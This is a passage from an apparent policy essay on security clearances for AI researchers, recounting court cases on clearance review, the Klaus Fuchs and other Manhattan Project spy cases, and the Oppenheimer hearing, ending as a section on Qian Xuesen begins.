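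### What the courts refuse to examine

The case that largely closed the courts to people in her position concerned Thomas Egan, who began work in 1981 as a laborer at a naval base in Bremerton, Washington, that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier firearm convictions that he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. Egan answered that he had served his sentences, had misunderstood the form and had not had a problem with alcohol for three years. He could not do any job at the base without a clearance, so the Navy dismissed him.

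Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that reviews dismissals of federal employees. An official there ruled in his favor because the Navy had not shown that it had properly weighed his conduct against the needs of national security. The full Board decided that it had no power to review how the Navy had weighed his conduct, but a federal appeals court disagreed.

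In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court sided with the Navy. The Merit Systems Protection Board could check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but could not review the reasons for the refusal. Justice Blackmun wrote that nobody has a "right" to a clearance. He described granting one as a prediction of what a person might do under pressure, and said a refusal may rest on something as blameless as having close relatives in a hostile country. He accepted that such predictions were "an inexact science at best", a phrase from an earlier ruling, but concluded that outsiders without expertise were no better placed to decide how much error was acceptable.

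His conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A judge doesn't need to predict espionage to ask whether a security officer had the facts right or acted out of prejudice, though it is reasonable to doubt that a judge could predict it better than the officer. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, Fisher (2009), a constitutional specialist at the Law Library of Congress, also argues that later readers stretched the case. Fisher observes that it began as a dispute over what Congress had meant in a statute, and that the Court strayed into the president's constitutional powers. Executive officials have since cited it to claim much broader authority over foreign policy and secrets.

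Under the opinion, judicial restraint is the rule "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", so a statute that created clearances for AI researchers could also create independent review of refusals. Because Blackmun relied on the president's control of government secrets, it is uncertain whether *Egan* would protect a decision to bar someone from private research that involved no such secrets.

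### A physicist without a hearing

Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, an Egyptian-born nuclear physicist and American citizen, began working in 1990 at Bettis Laboratory, near Pittsburgh, which designs reactors for warships. He kept his clearance through at least five re-evaluations. The facts in the Third Circuit's *El-Ganayni v. United States Department of Energy* (2010) come from his complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. He helped found a mosque, criticized the FBI and the war in Iraq in speeches there, and served as a prison imam. Prison officials objected to a book he had given inmates, *The Miracle in the Ant*, which described ants that burst open to spray attackers with deadly secretions.

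In October 2007 the laboratory's security manager questioned El-Ganayni about the speeches, the book and whether he supported suicide bombings, and suspended his clearance. A January 2008 letter to him alleged sympathetic association with a saboteur, spy, terrorist or other listed enemy, along with "conflicting allegiances". The phrases came from the department's criteria at the time, and the letter gave no details. El-Ganayni asked for a hearing, and the department began the process but then stopped it. In May the acting deputy secretary certified that a hearing would reveal classified information, and revoked the clearance. El-Ganayni lost his job three days later. *El-Ganayni v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the ACLU of Pennsylvania's announcement of the suit it filed for him, called the refusal to let him contest the decision "unprecedented".

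He sued for discrimination and for retaliation against his speech and religion. He asked only for the chance to contest the loss of his clearance, not for its return. The judges held that they could hear constitutional claims about how an agency revokes a clearance, but that he could not win his. They wrote that his retaliation claim "could never be meaningfully litigated; the outcome is preordained." To prove it, he had to show that his speeches had been a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. A court would have to learn the department's reasons and test whether they were honest, and the judges read *Egan* as forbidding both.

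His remaining argument was that the department had broken its own rules by cancelling the hearing. Courts do review such claims, but a 1995 executive order lets an agency head withhold the usual procedures by certifying that they would damage national security, and it makes that certification conclusive. Secretary Samuel Bodman had signed one, so the judges concluded that the department had followed its rules. They did not decide what would happen if a secretary openly admitted revoking a clearance because of someone's religion.

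Other courts have reached similar results. The D.C. Circuit's *Ronnie Foote v. Ernest Moniz* describes an earlier case in which Justice Department job applicants who failed to get clearances sued under federal employment discrimination law, and the court refused to review the decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Court Says Review of Security Clearance Dispute is “Prohibited”* reports on a clearance dispute at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in which the judge held that it made no difference whether the employee's allegations were true.

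The engineer therefore gets a hearing only if the Secretary allows it. If she believes the department is punishing her for whistleblowing, she can complain to its inspector general, but the case against her continues in the meantime. For most other kinds of bias, she has no practical remedy outside the executive branch.

### What investigators can find

Background investigations are best at finding things that were recorded or witnessed. The Navy learned of the firearm convictions that Egan had left off his form. A credit report will show the engineer's debts, and a former colleague may mention a business partner abroad whom the engineer did not list. Investigators also test her honesty by comparing her answers with other sources, and adjudicators may learn more from that than from the debts or the partner.

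A belief she has never voiced leaves no such evidence. If she secretly wants another country to have the data but pays her bills, obeys the law and has no suspicious contacts, investigators will find nothing unfavorable, and officials will clear her under the first default in Part 710. Interviews with neighbors help only if she has confided in somebody. Investigators also cannot discover a decision she has not yet made. She may be loyal when she signs the form and change her mind ten years later, after a war, a grievance or an approach from a foreign intelligence service.

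Officials also have little chance to learn from their mistakes. When the government catches a spy, it discovers one clearance it should have refused or withdrawn. But people it wrongly refuses never handle the secrets, so they cannot show they would have protected them, and nobody knows how many such people there are.

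## Klaus Fuchs and the other wartime atomic spies

British and American officials admitted Klaus Fuchs to secret atomic work, or decided to keep him in it, at least five times between 1941 and 1947. Fuchs, a German-born theoretical physicist, was passing what he learned to the Soviet Union for most of those years. Four Americans on the Manhattan Project also spied for the Soviets: Theodore Hall, David Greenglass, George Koval and Oscar Seborer. All five got in before Congress passed the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, so their success is not in itself evidence against the Q clearance. Their cases are still useful because historians now know a good deal about what investigators could have found.

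### A refugee whom the British project needed

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party as a student in 1932 and spoke at its public meetings in Kiel. He went into hiding after the Nazis took power and reached England in September 1933. He earned a doctorate at Bristol, then moved to Edinburgh to work for the physicist Max Born, another refugee. When war broke out, British officials had to classify him as an enemy alien. Born gave him a reference stating that he had belonged to the Social Democratic Party from 1930 to 1932 and opposed the Nazis. The reference was accurate, but it left out that the Social Democrats had expelled him for offering to speak for the Communist candidate for president, and that he had then joined the Communists.

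Police interned Fuchs in June 1940, and the government sent him to a camp in Canada. There he joined a discussion group led by Hans Kahle, a German Communist who had fought in the Spanish Civil War. Israel Halperin, a mathematics professor, sent him magazines at the request of Fuchs's sister. By January 1941 Fuchs was back in Edinburgh.

Rudolf Peierls, a German-Jewish physicist who had become British in 1940, was working at Birmingham on Tube Alloys, the code name for Britain's atomic bomb project. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes his recollection that most competent theorists were already doing something important, so he asked for Fuchs, whose work he respected. Officials told him he could not reveal what the job was about. He answered that Fuchs would be no use without knowing exactly what the team was trying to do, and that there was "no half-way house". The officials gave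 in.

Peierls remembered Fuchs getting full clearance before starting work in May 1941. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, by an independent researcher, uses Peierls's own letters to show that Fuchs started first and was cleared several months later. According to Kassimeris and Price's *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (2023), MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had concerns about Fuchs, but Peierls vouched for him. Some MI5 staff were later horrified at how carelessly the ministries in charge had proceeded.

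Fuchs never denied his communist connections, according to a BBC account reprinted in Macau Daily Times' *This day in history*, so ignorance does not explain the decision to clear him. Kassimeris and Price found that British officials cleared a significant number of scientists with similar politics during the war. The officials put winning the war first and would have refused the same people in peacetime.

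The Soviet intelligence file that Spartacus Educational quotes dates Fuchs's recruitment to August 1941. *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, the National Archives' description of his MI5 file, gives 1942 as the year he offered his services to the Soviets, as did Fuchs himself. If the Soviet date is right, he may have become a spy while British officials were still deciding whether to trust him. He made contact through Jürgen Kuczynski, a German communist teaching in London, and soon had a regular courier so that he would not need excuses to travel.

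In the summer of 1942 the government made Fuchs a British subject, despite wartime restrictions on naturalization, and he signed a declaration under the Official Secrets Act. From then on he could go abroad as a member of a British team.

### Washington takes London's word

Late in 1943 Britain sent Fuchs and Peierls to New York to work with the Manhattan Project on enriching uranium. MI5 reconsidered the risk, and its Major Garrett concluded that Fuchs would be safer in America, where he would find it hard to make contact with communists. Garrett was thinking of a party member who needed other members around him, but Soviet intelligence gave Fuchs a new courier, a Philadelphia chemist named Harry Gold, who met him early in 1944. The British also decided not to tell the Americans too much about Fuchs's background.

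According to the FBI's internal summary of the Fuchs case, an April 1943 agreement allowed the Bureau to investigate people on the bomb project only if military intelligence requested it. The Army never requested an investigation of Fuchs or anyone else in the British mission. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, relied on an assurance from the British Supply Mission that British security had cleared all of them before they sailed. The FBI learned Fuchs's name in March 1944, after asking who was in the mission, and heard in August that he was moving to Los Alamos, but under the agreement it could not investigate him without a request.

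The FBI had an interest in blaming the Army, but Carroll Wilson, general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, confirmed the central point in February 1950. He said the Commission accepted British and Canadian clearances of those countries' own personnel, and that they accepted American clearances in return.

Under this arrangement, neither government had all the evidence about Fuchs. The British had his political record and had already discounted it. Some of the most telling evidence was in Massachusetts, where his sister Kristel lived with her American husband, Robert Heineman, who had been a member of the Communist Party in Cambridge. Fuchs spent Christmas 1943 with them. A routine American check on his relatives could have found the Heinemans, but no American investigator was assigned to do one.

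### A theorist outside the compartments

In August 1944 Fuchs joined the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos under Hans Bethe. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr 2020), a study by a historian at Los Alamos, explains that the laboratory was compartmentalized so that ordinary employees received only the information they needed for their assigned tasks, while scientific staff had broader access. Fuchs could attend technical meetings that cut across the divisions, and he knew something about the work of every major part of the laboratory.

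His subject would have given him much of this access anyway. The laboratory had found in 1944 that plutonium made in reactors would not work in the simpler gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of material into another. It had to use explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it could sustain a runaway chain reaction. To calculate whether the squeeze would be strong and even, a theorist needed to know the size of the ball, the behavior of the metal under pressure, the shape and timing of the explosive charges, and the moment at which a neutron source should fire. Together those inputs come close to specifying the bomb. Fuchs could not have done the calculation if security officers had withheld any of them.

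The need-to-know rule offered little protection against Fuchs, because his work required access to the secrets. The separation between sites did not help much either. Before he came to Los Alamos, he had been a consultant to the Kellex Corporation, which designed the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and he had developed the theory of the plant's control system. Carr calls him nearly unique among senior researchers in having detailed knowledge of both weapon design and the production of bomb material. Aschenbrenner guesses that only dozens of people need the details of any one AI breakthrough, but someone in Fuchs's position would be among them.

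Compartments worked better against lower-level staff. Greenglass was a semi-skilled machinist who knew the shapes of the explosive charges and how workers cast them. Seborer worked on the electrical circuit that set off the detonators. Even so, laboratory policy allowed safes to stay open as long as an authorized person was watching them. Ralph Carlisle Smith, a laboratory security official, acknowledged in 1956 that someone in Seborer's postwar division with even limited knowledge of nuclear physics could have worked out the principle of implosion, though that is far less detailed than the dimensions Fuchs had.

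### What the Soviet Union gained

After his arrest, Fuchs said he had given the Soviets a sketch of the implosion bomb with its important dimensions, the design of its neutron source, the critical masses of plutonium and uranium-235, the alloy that kept the plutonium stable, and what he knew of gaseous diffusion. He also gave them American production rates, from which they could estimate the size of the stockpile, and warned them in June 1945 that the United States would test a bomb the following month.

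The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Nuclear Museum reports that some experts think Fuchs sped this up by one to two years, and History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. Fuchs first told his interrogators that he had saved the Soviets several years, then that his information alone could have saved them at least one year.

Opinion about his importance has varied more. The official history of Britain's nuclear program implied that he was a second-rate scientist passing on other people's work, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), and some academics argued that the Soviets would have built the bomb anyway. Carr considers his contribution decisive and quotes Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior Soviet bomb scientists, who wrote that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs. But when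 former intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb in the 1990s, Soviet scientists angrily published the secret record to show what they had done themselves. They admitted that the stolen material had kept them off false trails, but pointed out that it left many problems they had to solve on their own.

The time that espionage saved the Soviets is hard to estimate because they needed plutonium as well as a workable design, and could not test a bomb until they had both. Suppose enough plutonium was ready in 1949. If Soviet physicists would have finished a design unaided in 1950, a stolen design would have saved a year, however early it arrived. If they would have finished in 1948, the theft would have saved them work but not brought the test forward. Historians think the supply of uranium largely set the pace of the Soviet program, which limits how much time a stolen design could have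 saved. Fuchs similarly thought he had helped because the Soviets could start on the explosive part early and have it ready when the plutonium was.

Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet project, further reduced the time that espionage saved. He did not entirely trust his spies or his scientists, and used the intelligence mainly to check the scientists' results. Most of the scientists did not know the intelligence existed and repeated much of the work. History Today also notes that the CIA estimated in 1946 that the Soviets might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The gap between that forecast and the actual test does not measure the effect of espionage, since the CIA could have misjudged Soviet industry. One to two years is a reasonable estimate of the time saved, but it depends on a guess about how quickly Soviet designers would have worked without help.

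The hydrogen bomb is a clearer case. Fuchs attended a conference on it at Los Alamos in 1946 and later told the Soviets what he knew. Most scholars accept Bethe's judgment that this was of little use, because the design then under study was a dead end and the Americans didn't find a workable one until 1951. The news of his spying may have mattered more. On January 31, 1950, four days after Fuchs signed a confession, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the case affected that order but says it certainly influenced Truman's next one.

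### Harwell, and a visit in 1947

Fuchs went back to Britain in the summer of 1946 to head theoretical physics at Harwell, the new atomic research establishment. By then, Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed atomic research to the Soviets during the war, had confessed in February, and MI5 was re-examining its information on atomic scientists who were foreign-born or believed to be on the far left.

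Michael Serpell, an MI5 officer, argued that Fuchs's quiet political behavior in Britain did nothing to reduce the danger, but his colleagues ignored him. Late in 1946 Henry Arnold, Harwell's security officer, also reported concerns. MI5 kept Fuchs under surveillance for several months from January 1947 and found nothing. Kassimeris and Price explain that Fuchs had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. He resumed the meetings later in 1947 and continued them until early 1949.

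MI5 also had a lead from Canada. A notebook belonging to Halperin, a man questioned by the Canadian Royal Commission on Soviet spying, included Klaus Fuchs in a long list of names. The Canadians promptly passed this information to Britain. In April 1950 the Lord Chancellor, Viscount Jowitt, corrected his earlier denial that there was any truth in press stories about this, in a statement printed in Hansard's *HL Deb 05 April 1950 vol 166 c817* (1950). He added that later events had given the name a significance it did not have at the time. That was partly fair, since most people in an address book are not spies, but Fuchs was a former Communist whom two security officers already distrusted.

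In May 1948 Harwell dismissed three junior researchers for their communist connections. Fuchs, who had been a party member himself, stayed on as head of a department. In principle MI5 now ranked a refugee scientist's possible danger above the value of his work, but Fuchs's value probably still counted in his favour.

The Americans approved Fuchs again in November 1947, and this time the Atomic Energy Act was in force. A British scientific official in Washington wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission on October 22 to request his clearance. Wilson granted it on November 7, and Fuchs landed in New York four days later. He attended a meeting of the committee through which the United States, Britain and Canada exchanged atomic secrets. Its British co-secretary, Donald Maclean, was also a Soviet spy.

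The FBI found no sign that the Commission had sent it Fuchs's name, even for a check against its files. The Bureau believed that even the Act's allowance for people already admitted by the Manhattan Project required the Commission to request an investigation immediately. It could not recall the Commission ever requesting one on a British or Canadian scientist. Congress had written the vetting requirement into law fifteen months earlier, but the Commission was already making exceptions to it because it customarily trusted its allies.

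### Decrypted cables and a confession

American codebreakers in a program called Venona eventually identified Fuchs from Soviet messages. Soviet clerks turned a message into numbers with a codebook and then added random digits from a page of a pad. If nobody ever uses the page again, the result is unbreakable. But during the war, the Soviets produced some pages twice. If p₁ and p₂ are two coded messages and k is the page of random digits added to both, subtracting one intercepted text from the other gives (p₁ + k) − (p₂ + k) = p₁ − p₂. The random digits cancel out, and codebreakers can look for patterns in what remains. The Army's codebreakers at Arlington Hall in Virginia used this method on cables sent between 1940 and 1948. They could read only parts of the cables, often years late, and the Soviets used code names for their agents.

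One agent, codenamed "Rest" and later "Charles", was a member of the British mission who had passed on a scientific paper in June 1944. The FBI showed this material to British representatives in April 1949. On August 29 the Atomic Energy Commission sent the FBI a document by K. Fuchs that matched the paper in the cable. Frank Close, a biographer of Fuchs, credits Britain's own codebreakers with the clear proof.

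Someone other than its writer could have stolen the paper, so MI5 suspected both Fuchs and Peierls, tapped their telephones and opened their mail. Meanwhile, the FBI searched its files and found Fuchs's name in Halperin's notebook and on a captured German list of communists and Soviet agents. It also noted that his sister's husband had been a Communist Party member. This evidence fitted the suspicion well, but nobody had put it together before the cables gave them a reason to look.

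The two governments would not reveal in court that they could read Soviet cables, so they needed a confession. Fuchs had told Arnold in October 1949 that his father had accepted a chair at Leipzig, in East Germany, which gave officials a safe reason to question him. William Skardon, an MI5 interrogator, began questioning him in December. Fuchs at first denied everything, then confessed on January 24, 1950. His biographer Nancy Thorndike Greenspan argues that Skardon had told Fuchs he could stay at Harwell if he admitted his earlier spying. Fuchs mentioned such an offer in his written statement.

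Police arrested Fuchs on February 2. According to *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history post, he pleaded guilty on March 1 to four charges under the Official Secrets Act, in a trial that lasted less than ninety minutes, and received the maximum sentence of fourteen years. The judge reasoned that the crime could not be treason because the Soviet Union had been an ally. Fuchs served nine years and then resumed his career in East Germany.

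Fuchs also led investigators to other spies, but not quickly. British rules kept the FBI from questioning a prisoner awaiting trial, and the Home Office then resisted letting a foreign agency question him at all. The Bureau complained that this had seriously impaired its search for his American contacts. Although the two governments had accepted each other's clearances almost without discussion, they took more than three months to arrange an interview with a convicted spy. When FBI agents saw Fuchs in London, between May 20 and June 2, he identified Gold from photographs.

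In March 1950 the FBI proposed that allied governments send a written report on each person they cleared, and that each person fill in a questionnaire the FBI could see. Britain introduced positive vetting, a more intrusive investigation of people in atomic work. MI5 also watched Fuchs's closest colleagues for years, which was an early part of the wider backlash against scientists.

### Four Americans

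Theodore Hall was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944 as a junior physicist working on the plutonium bomb. He approached the Soviets himself that autumn, and later explained that he had feared an American monopoly on atomic weapons. At his age, he had very little history for an investigator to examine. The Venona cables led the FBI to him around 1950, but he did not confess, and prosecutors could not charge him without exposing the cables. In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, Klehr and Haynes (2019) describe how former Soviet intelligence officers invented a different Los Alamos spy, "Perseus", to protect Hall while he was alive and unexposed. The government released the cables in 1995. Hall made a guarded admission in 1997 and died two years later.

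David Greenglass, an Army machinist from New York, shared the communist politics of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, and spied for Rosenberg's network. The Army assigned him to Los Alamos although he had belonged to the Young Communist League. His courier, Gold, was arrested in May 1950 and led the FBI to him in June. Greenglass confessed, testified against the Rosenbergs and spent nearly a decade in prison.

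George Koval was born in Iowa, but his family moved to the Soviet Union in 1932, and he studied chemistry in Moscow. Soviet military intelligence trained him and sent him back to the United States in 1940. The Army drafted him, gave him technical training and posted him to Oak Ridge, where he monitored radiation and could move between buildings. He later worked at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that processed polonium for the bomb's neutron source. He hid his years in the Soviet Union. He left the United States in 1948 and died in Moscow in 2006. The public learned of him in 2007, when President Putin gave him a posthumous award.

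Oscar Seborer, an electrical engineering student from a communist family in New York, joined the Army in October 1942, served at Oak Ridge and reached Los Alamos in December 1944. His superiors thought highly of him and competed for his time. He passed information through Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for the Soviet trading company Amtorg, but Klehr and Haynes admit that nobody knows exactly what it was. Needleman claimed that Seborer had handed over the "formula for the 'A' bomb", but a Soviet intelligence message of 1947 described his group as hardly used. The New York Times suggested in 2020 that Seborer probably knew more than the other Los Alamos spies. Carr rejects this, and he is surely right, given Seborer's rank and duties.

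Of these cases, Seborer's later career is the best test of peacetime screening. In 1947 Soviet intelligence hoped to get him back into Los Alamos, and on May 28 he applied for a civilian job there. The job now required an FBI investigation under the Act, and he withdrew after a month. The investigation may have deterred him, but nobody has established why he withdrew.

The Navy then hired him at a sonar laboratory in Connecticut. In August 1949 the commanding officer recommended removing him as a security risk. Within three weeks a review board overturned the recommendation and asked for further investigation. In April 1950 the laboratory decided it could keep him. He transferred to Washington, where another officer reported him. As the only person in his unit without a clearance, he resigned in June 1951. A month later he sailed for Europe with his brother Stuart, and in 1952 they defected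 to the Soviet bloc.

Stuart Seborer, whom Klehr and Haynes identify as a likely member of the same ring, worked for the Army as a civilian. In January 1949 an Army memo recommended firing him for communist associations, based on anonymous accusations. He indignantly denied the associations, people who knew him vouched for him, and a general dropped the case in June. The following year officials refused him a clearance for a possible State Department job.

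The reviewers had noticed the brothers' communist associations but had no idea that either was a spy. The FBI learned of the spying only from Jack Childs, an informant inside the American Communist Party, in whom Needleman began confiding in late 1954. In an internal memo, the FBI reassured senior officials that it was "not vulnerable" to blame for the delay, since the loyalty investigations had found no hint of espionage. To protect Childs, it did not investigate fully. The case stayed in its files until Klehr and Haynes published it in 2019.

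| Spy | Access | Motive | Warning signs | What exposed him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Bomb theory, uranium enrichment, later British research | Communism | Party membership in Germany, which officials discounted | Decrypted cables in 1949, then a confession |
| Theodore Hall | Physics of the plutonium bomb | Fear of an American monopoly | Very few at 18 | Decrypted cables, public in 1995 |
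| David Greenglass | Shapes and casting of explosive charges | Communism and family ties | Young Communist League | Confession of his courier in 1950 |
| George Koval | Oak Ridge plants, polonium processing | Trained Soviet agent | Eight hidden years in the Soviet Union | Russian award in 2007 |
| Oscar Seborer | Detonating circuit, some weapon assembly | Communism | Communist siblings | FBI informant in 1954–55, public in 2019 |

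Personnel screening did not expose any of the five as a spy. Codebreakers found Fuchs and Hall, a courier identified Greenglass, and an informant heard about Seborer. In each case the evidence came from the Soviet side or from an accomplice. The five spied mainly out of political conviction, so officials would probably have learned very little from the credit checks that take up much of a modern investigation.

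### What a Q investigation would have changed

The failures of 1941 to 1945 do not count against the Q clearance, because the Army controlled the checks, nobody had to send the FBI a foreign scientist's name, and the Soviet Union was an ally. British officials had also knowingly decided to accept communists for the duration of the war. The Commission's approval of Fuchs in November 1947 is evidence against at least the system around the clearance, because officials accepted another government's word instead of carrying out a Q investigation.

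Under today's rules, Fuchs would not even be investigated for a clearance, because he was not an American citizen. The citizenship rule would not have stopped the other four, who were Americans. If Fuchs had been eligible, his party membership and his brother-in-law would have raised doubts about allegiance and foreign influence, which adjudicators must now resolve against the applicant. The judge at his hearing could not have considered how badly Peierls needed him, the argument that got him admitted.

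Koval would have had to account for where he lived and studied between 1932 and 1940, and an investigator looking in Iowa for his teachers and neighbors from those years would have found none. Greenglass and Seborer had visible communist ties, and the Navy's experience suggests that investigators would have found Seborer's. They might still have cleared him, since Stuart Seborer got through a review with a firm denial and good references, much as Fuchs had with Peierls's support.

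Hall would probably have passed a Q investigation. He had no employment history or foreign travel to examine, and he offered himself to the Soviets only after nine months at Los Alamos. Fuchs was already a spy when MI5 watched him in 1947, but MI5 did not discover this, even though its surveillance was more intrusive than anything in a normal Q investigation.

Fuchs began work in May 1941 while officials were still considering his clearance. That failure could also recur, because section 145's exception for declared wars would allow it.

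Strict screening for communist ties would have kept most of these spies out of the Manhattan Project and Tube Alloys, but the projects would have lost many scientists during the war who are not known to have betrayed any secrets. Such screening also depended on Soviet sympathizers joining a party, speaking at its meetings and having relatives who did the same, as they often did in the 1930s. An applicant today whose sympathies have never involved an organization would look to investigators much more like Hall than Fuchs.

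## Scientists who lost access: Oppenheimer, Qian Xuesen and Wen Ho Lee

British officials knew about Fuchs's communist past and cleared him anyway. Within four years of his confession, the United States had withdrawn the clearances of two leading scientists over similar associations, although nobody has shown that either betrayed a secret. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, lost his in 1950, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, in 1953. The government jailed Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, in 1999. He had broken serious security rules, but prosecutors never charged him with passing secrets.

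### The charges against Oppenheimer

By late 1953 Oppenheimer was only a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission, and his clearance would expire the following June. On November 7 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. According to the online history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the FBI thought Borden had distorted some of the facts, and a Commission security official called the letter "a rehash of old stuff". President Eisenhower nevertheless cut off Oppenheimer's access on December 3. In an edition of the hearing transcript, also titled *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Polenberg (2002) argues that the administration was less worried about Oppenheimer than about Senator Joseph McCarthy, who could attack it for doing nothing.

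Nichols (1953), in *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer*, set out the Commission's formal charges. He listed about two dozen reports, most of them about the years before 1944. They included reports that Oppenheimer had sponsored groups that Congress later labeled communist fronts, that he had belonged to a council of the Consumers Union, and that his wife, his brother and a former fiancée had been Communists. Nichols wrote that these allegations raised questions about Oppenheimer's loyalty "until disproved", so Oppenheimer had to clear himself.

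The most damaging report concerned Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at Berkeley. In late 1942 or early 1943, an acquaintance asked Chevalier to find out whether Oppenheimer would pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but told security officers nothing for months. When he reported it in August 1943, he withheld Chevalier's name and invented a story about three approaches. He named Chevalier that December, after General Groves ordered him to.

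The last charge concerned Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, the Commission's scientific advisory committee, which he chaired, recommended against a crash program to build the bomb, on technical, strategic, political and moral grounds. Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had kept opposing the weapon after President Truman approved it, persuaded other scientists not to work on it and slowed its development. Much of this came from the physicist Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate. The New York Review of Books describes his complaints to the FBI as the basis of the charges.

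### The hearing

Oppenheimer could have resigned, but he thought that would mean admitting he was unfit to serve. A three-man board, chaired by the university president Gordon Gray, heard forty witnesses between April 12 and May 6, 1954. Oppenheimer's lawyers could call any witness and cross-examine hostile ones, and everyone was polite.

The defense was nevertheless at a great disadvantage. The board members spent the week before the hearing reading FBI files with Roger Robb, the lawyer who would present the case against Oppenheimer. The material they read ran to about as many pages as the hearing's testimony. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, could not see the files or meet the board to respond to them. Officials also refused Garrison documents he had requested, then declassified some of them during cross-examination, when Oppenheimer had no time to prepare an answer.

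Robb received a Q clearance in eight days, but Garrison never got one. The Commission offered in January to process Garrison quickly, but he withdrew because it would not do the same for two colleagues. He applied again on March 26, and Commission chairman Lewis Strauss told Nichols not to give him emergency clearance, according to the Nichols diary cited in Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen*. Oppenheimer's lawyers had to leave the room four times while the board discussed classified matters.

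The FBI had also been tapping Oppenheimer's telephone since January. Agents passed what they heard about his meetings with his lawyers to Strauss, who gave it to Robb. The agent in charge at Newark twice questioned the surveillance, and reported in April that the tap had produced "absolutely no information of security interest". Strauss asked the FBI to continue the tap because he found it helpful. He had also chosen the board's members, and he later voted on the outcome as one of the five commissioners.

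The board voted two to one against restoring the clearance. It found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but the majority cited his disregard for security rules, his susceptibility to influence, his lack of candor and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. Ward Evans, a chemist, dissented. TIME's *THE ATOM* quotes his view that Oppenheimer was less of a risk than in 1947, when the Commission had cleared him. Nichols later answered this argument in part, saying he believed the Commission had known little about Oppenheimer's past in 1947 because Groves had given his secret files to the FBI.

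The commissioners upheld the refusal by four votes to one on June 28 and announced it the next day, just before the clearance would have expired anyway. Nichols had told them that Oppenheimer was "far from being indispensable", in a passage one commissioner quoted in the Atomic Energy Commission opinions. If they believed that, they could have let the clearance lapse and lost almost nothing. Garrison had proposed that the Commission restore the clearance but not consult Oppenheimer before June.

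### How advice became evidence

The board rejected the most serious part of the hydrogen bomb charge, finding that Oppenheimer had not openly opposed the project after Truman's decision or refused to cooperate with it. But it reasoned that other scientists knew his earlier views, that he had not told them he had changed his mind, and that this hurt recruitment. It also believed the work would have gone faster if he had been enthusiastic. The majority concluded that "whatever the motivation, the security interests of the United States were affected."

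An adjudicator normally asks whether someone will reveal secrets, but the board asked whether Oppenheimer's influence had been good for weapons policy. A loyal and discreet adviser can fail that second test by arguing persuasively for a policy the government rejects. Garrison objected that no scientist could safely advise the government if a security board might later measure his enthusiasm for its programs. I. I. Rabi, another physicist on the advisory committee, had opposed the hydrogen bomb in even stronger terms, yet he kept his clearance and succeeded Oppenheimer as committee chairman.

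The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) based its decision on "fundamental defects" of character and on associations with Communists. It said that neither the commissioners nor the board had attached importance to Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb, but the board's own report is hard to reconcile with that claim. The commissioners also gave six examples of his dishonesty. One was his account of how united the advisory committee had been against the bomb. Glenn Seaborg, a member who was absent, had written beforehand that he could not conclude that the country should hold back, and Oppenheimer did not report this.

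Thomas Murray, who voted with the majority, defended Oppenheimer's right to raise moral objections and wrote in a separate Atomic Energy Commission opinion that sincere opposition to policy "need not make a man a security risk". Smyth (1954), the only physicist among the commissioners, went further in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, arguing that character and associations matter only if they make a leak more likely. The government had followed Oppenheimer, opened his mail and checked his calls for much of eleven years, and had no evidence that he had ever revealed a secret. Smyth called the Chevalier lie inexcusable but thought one admitted mistake from 1943 could not outweigh that record.

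Smyth had the better argument. Oppenheimer's lie was a real ground for concern, but today's rules would also require adjudicators to consider how long ago he told it. The Energy Department released the full transcript in 2014. East Carolina University's *New Evidence in the Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer* cites scholars who thought the newly released testimony tended to exonerate him.

On December 16, 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision. She concluded that the Commission had "failed to follow its own rules" and that the failures were material to the fairness of the proceeding. She did not decide whether Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967, had been a security risk.

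### Qian Xuesen and the Chinese missile program

Qian, whose name Americans then spelled Tsien Hsue-shen, came to the United States in 1935 and became one of its leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and in 1945 he went to Germany with an American mission to interview Nazi scientists. The textbook *The American Promise* says he returned to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1949 to direct its jet propulsion center and applied for American citizenship.

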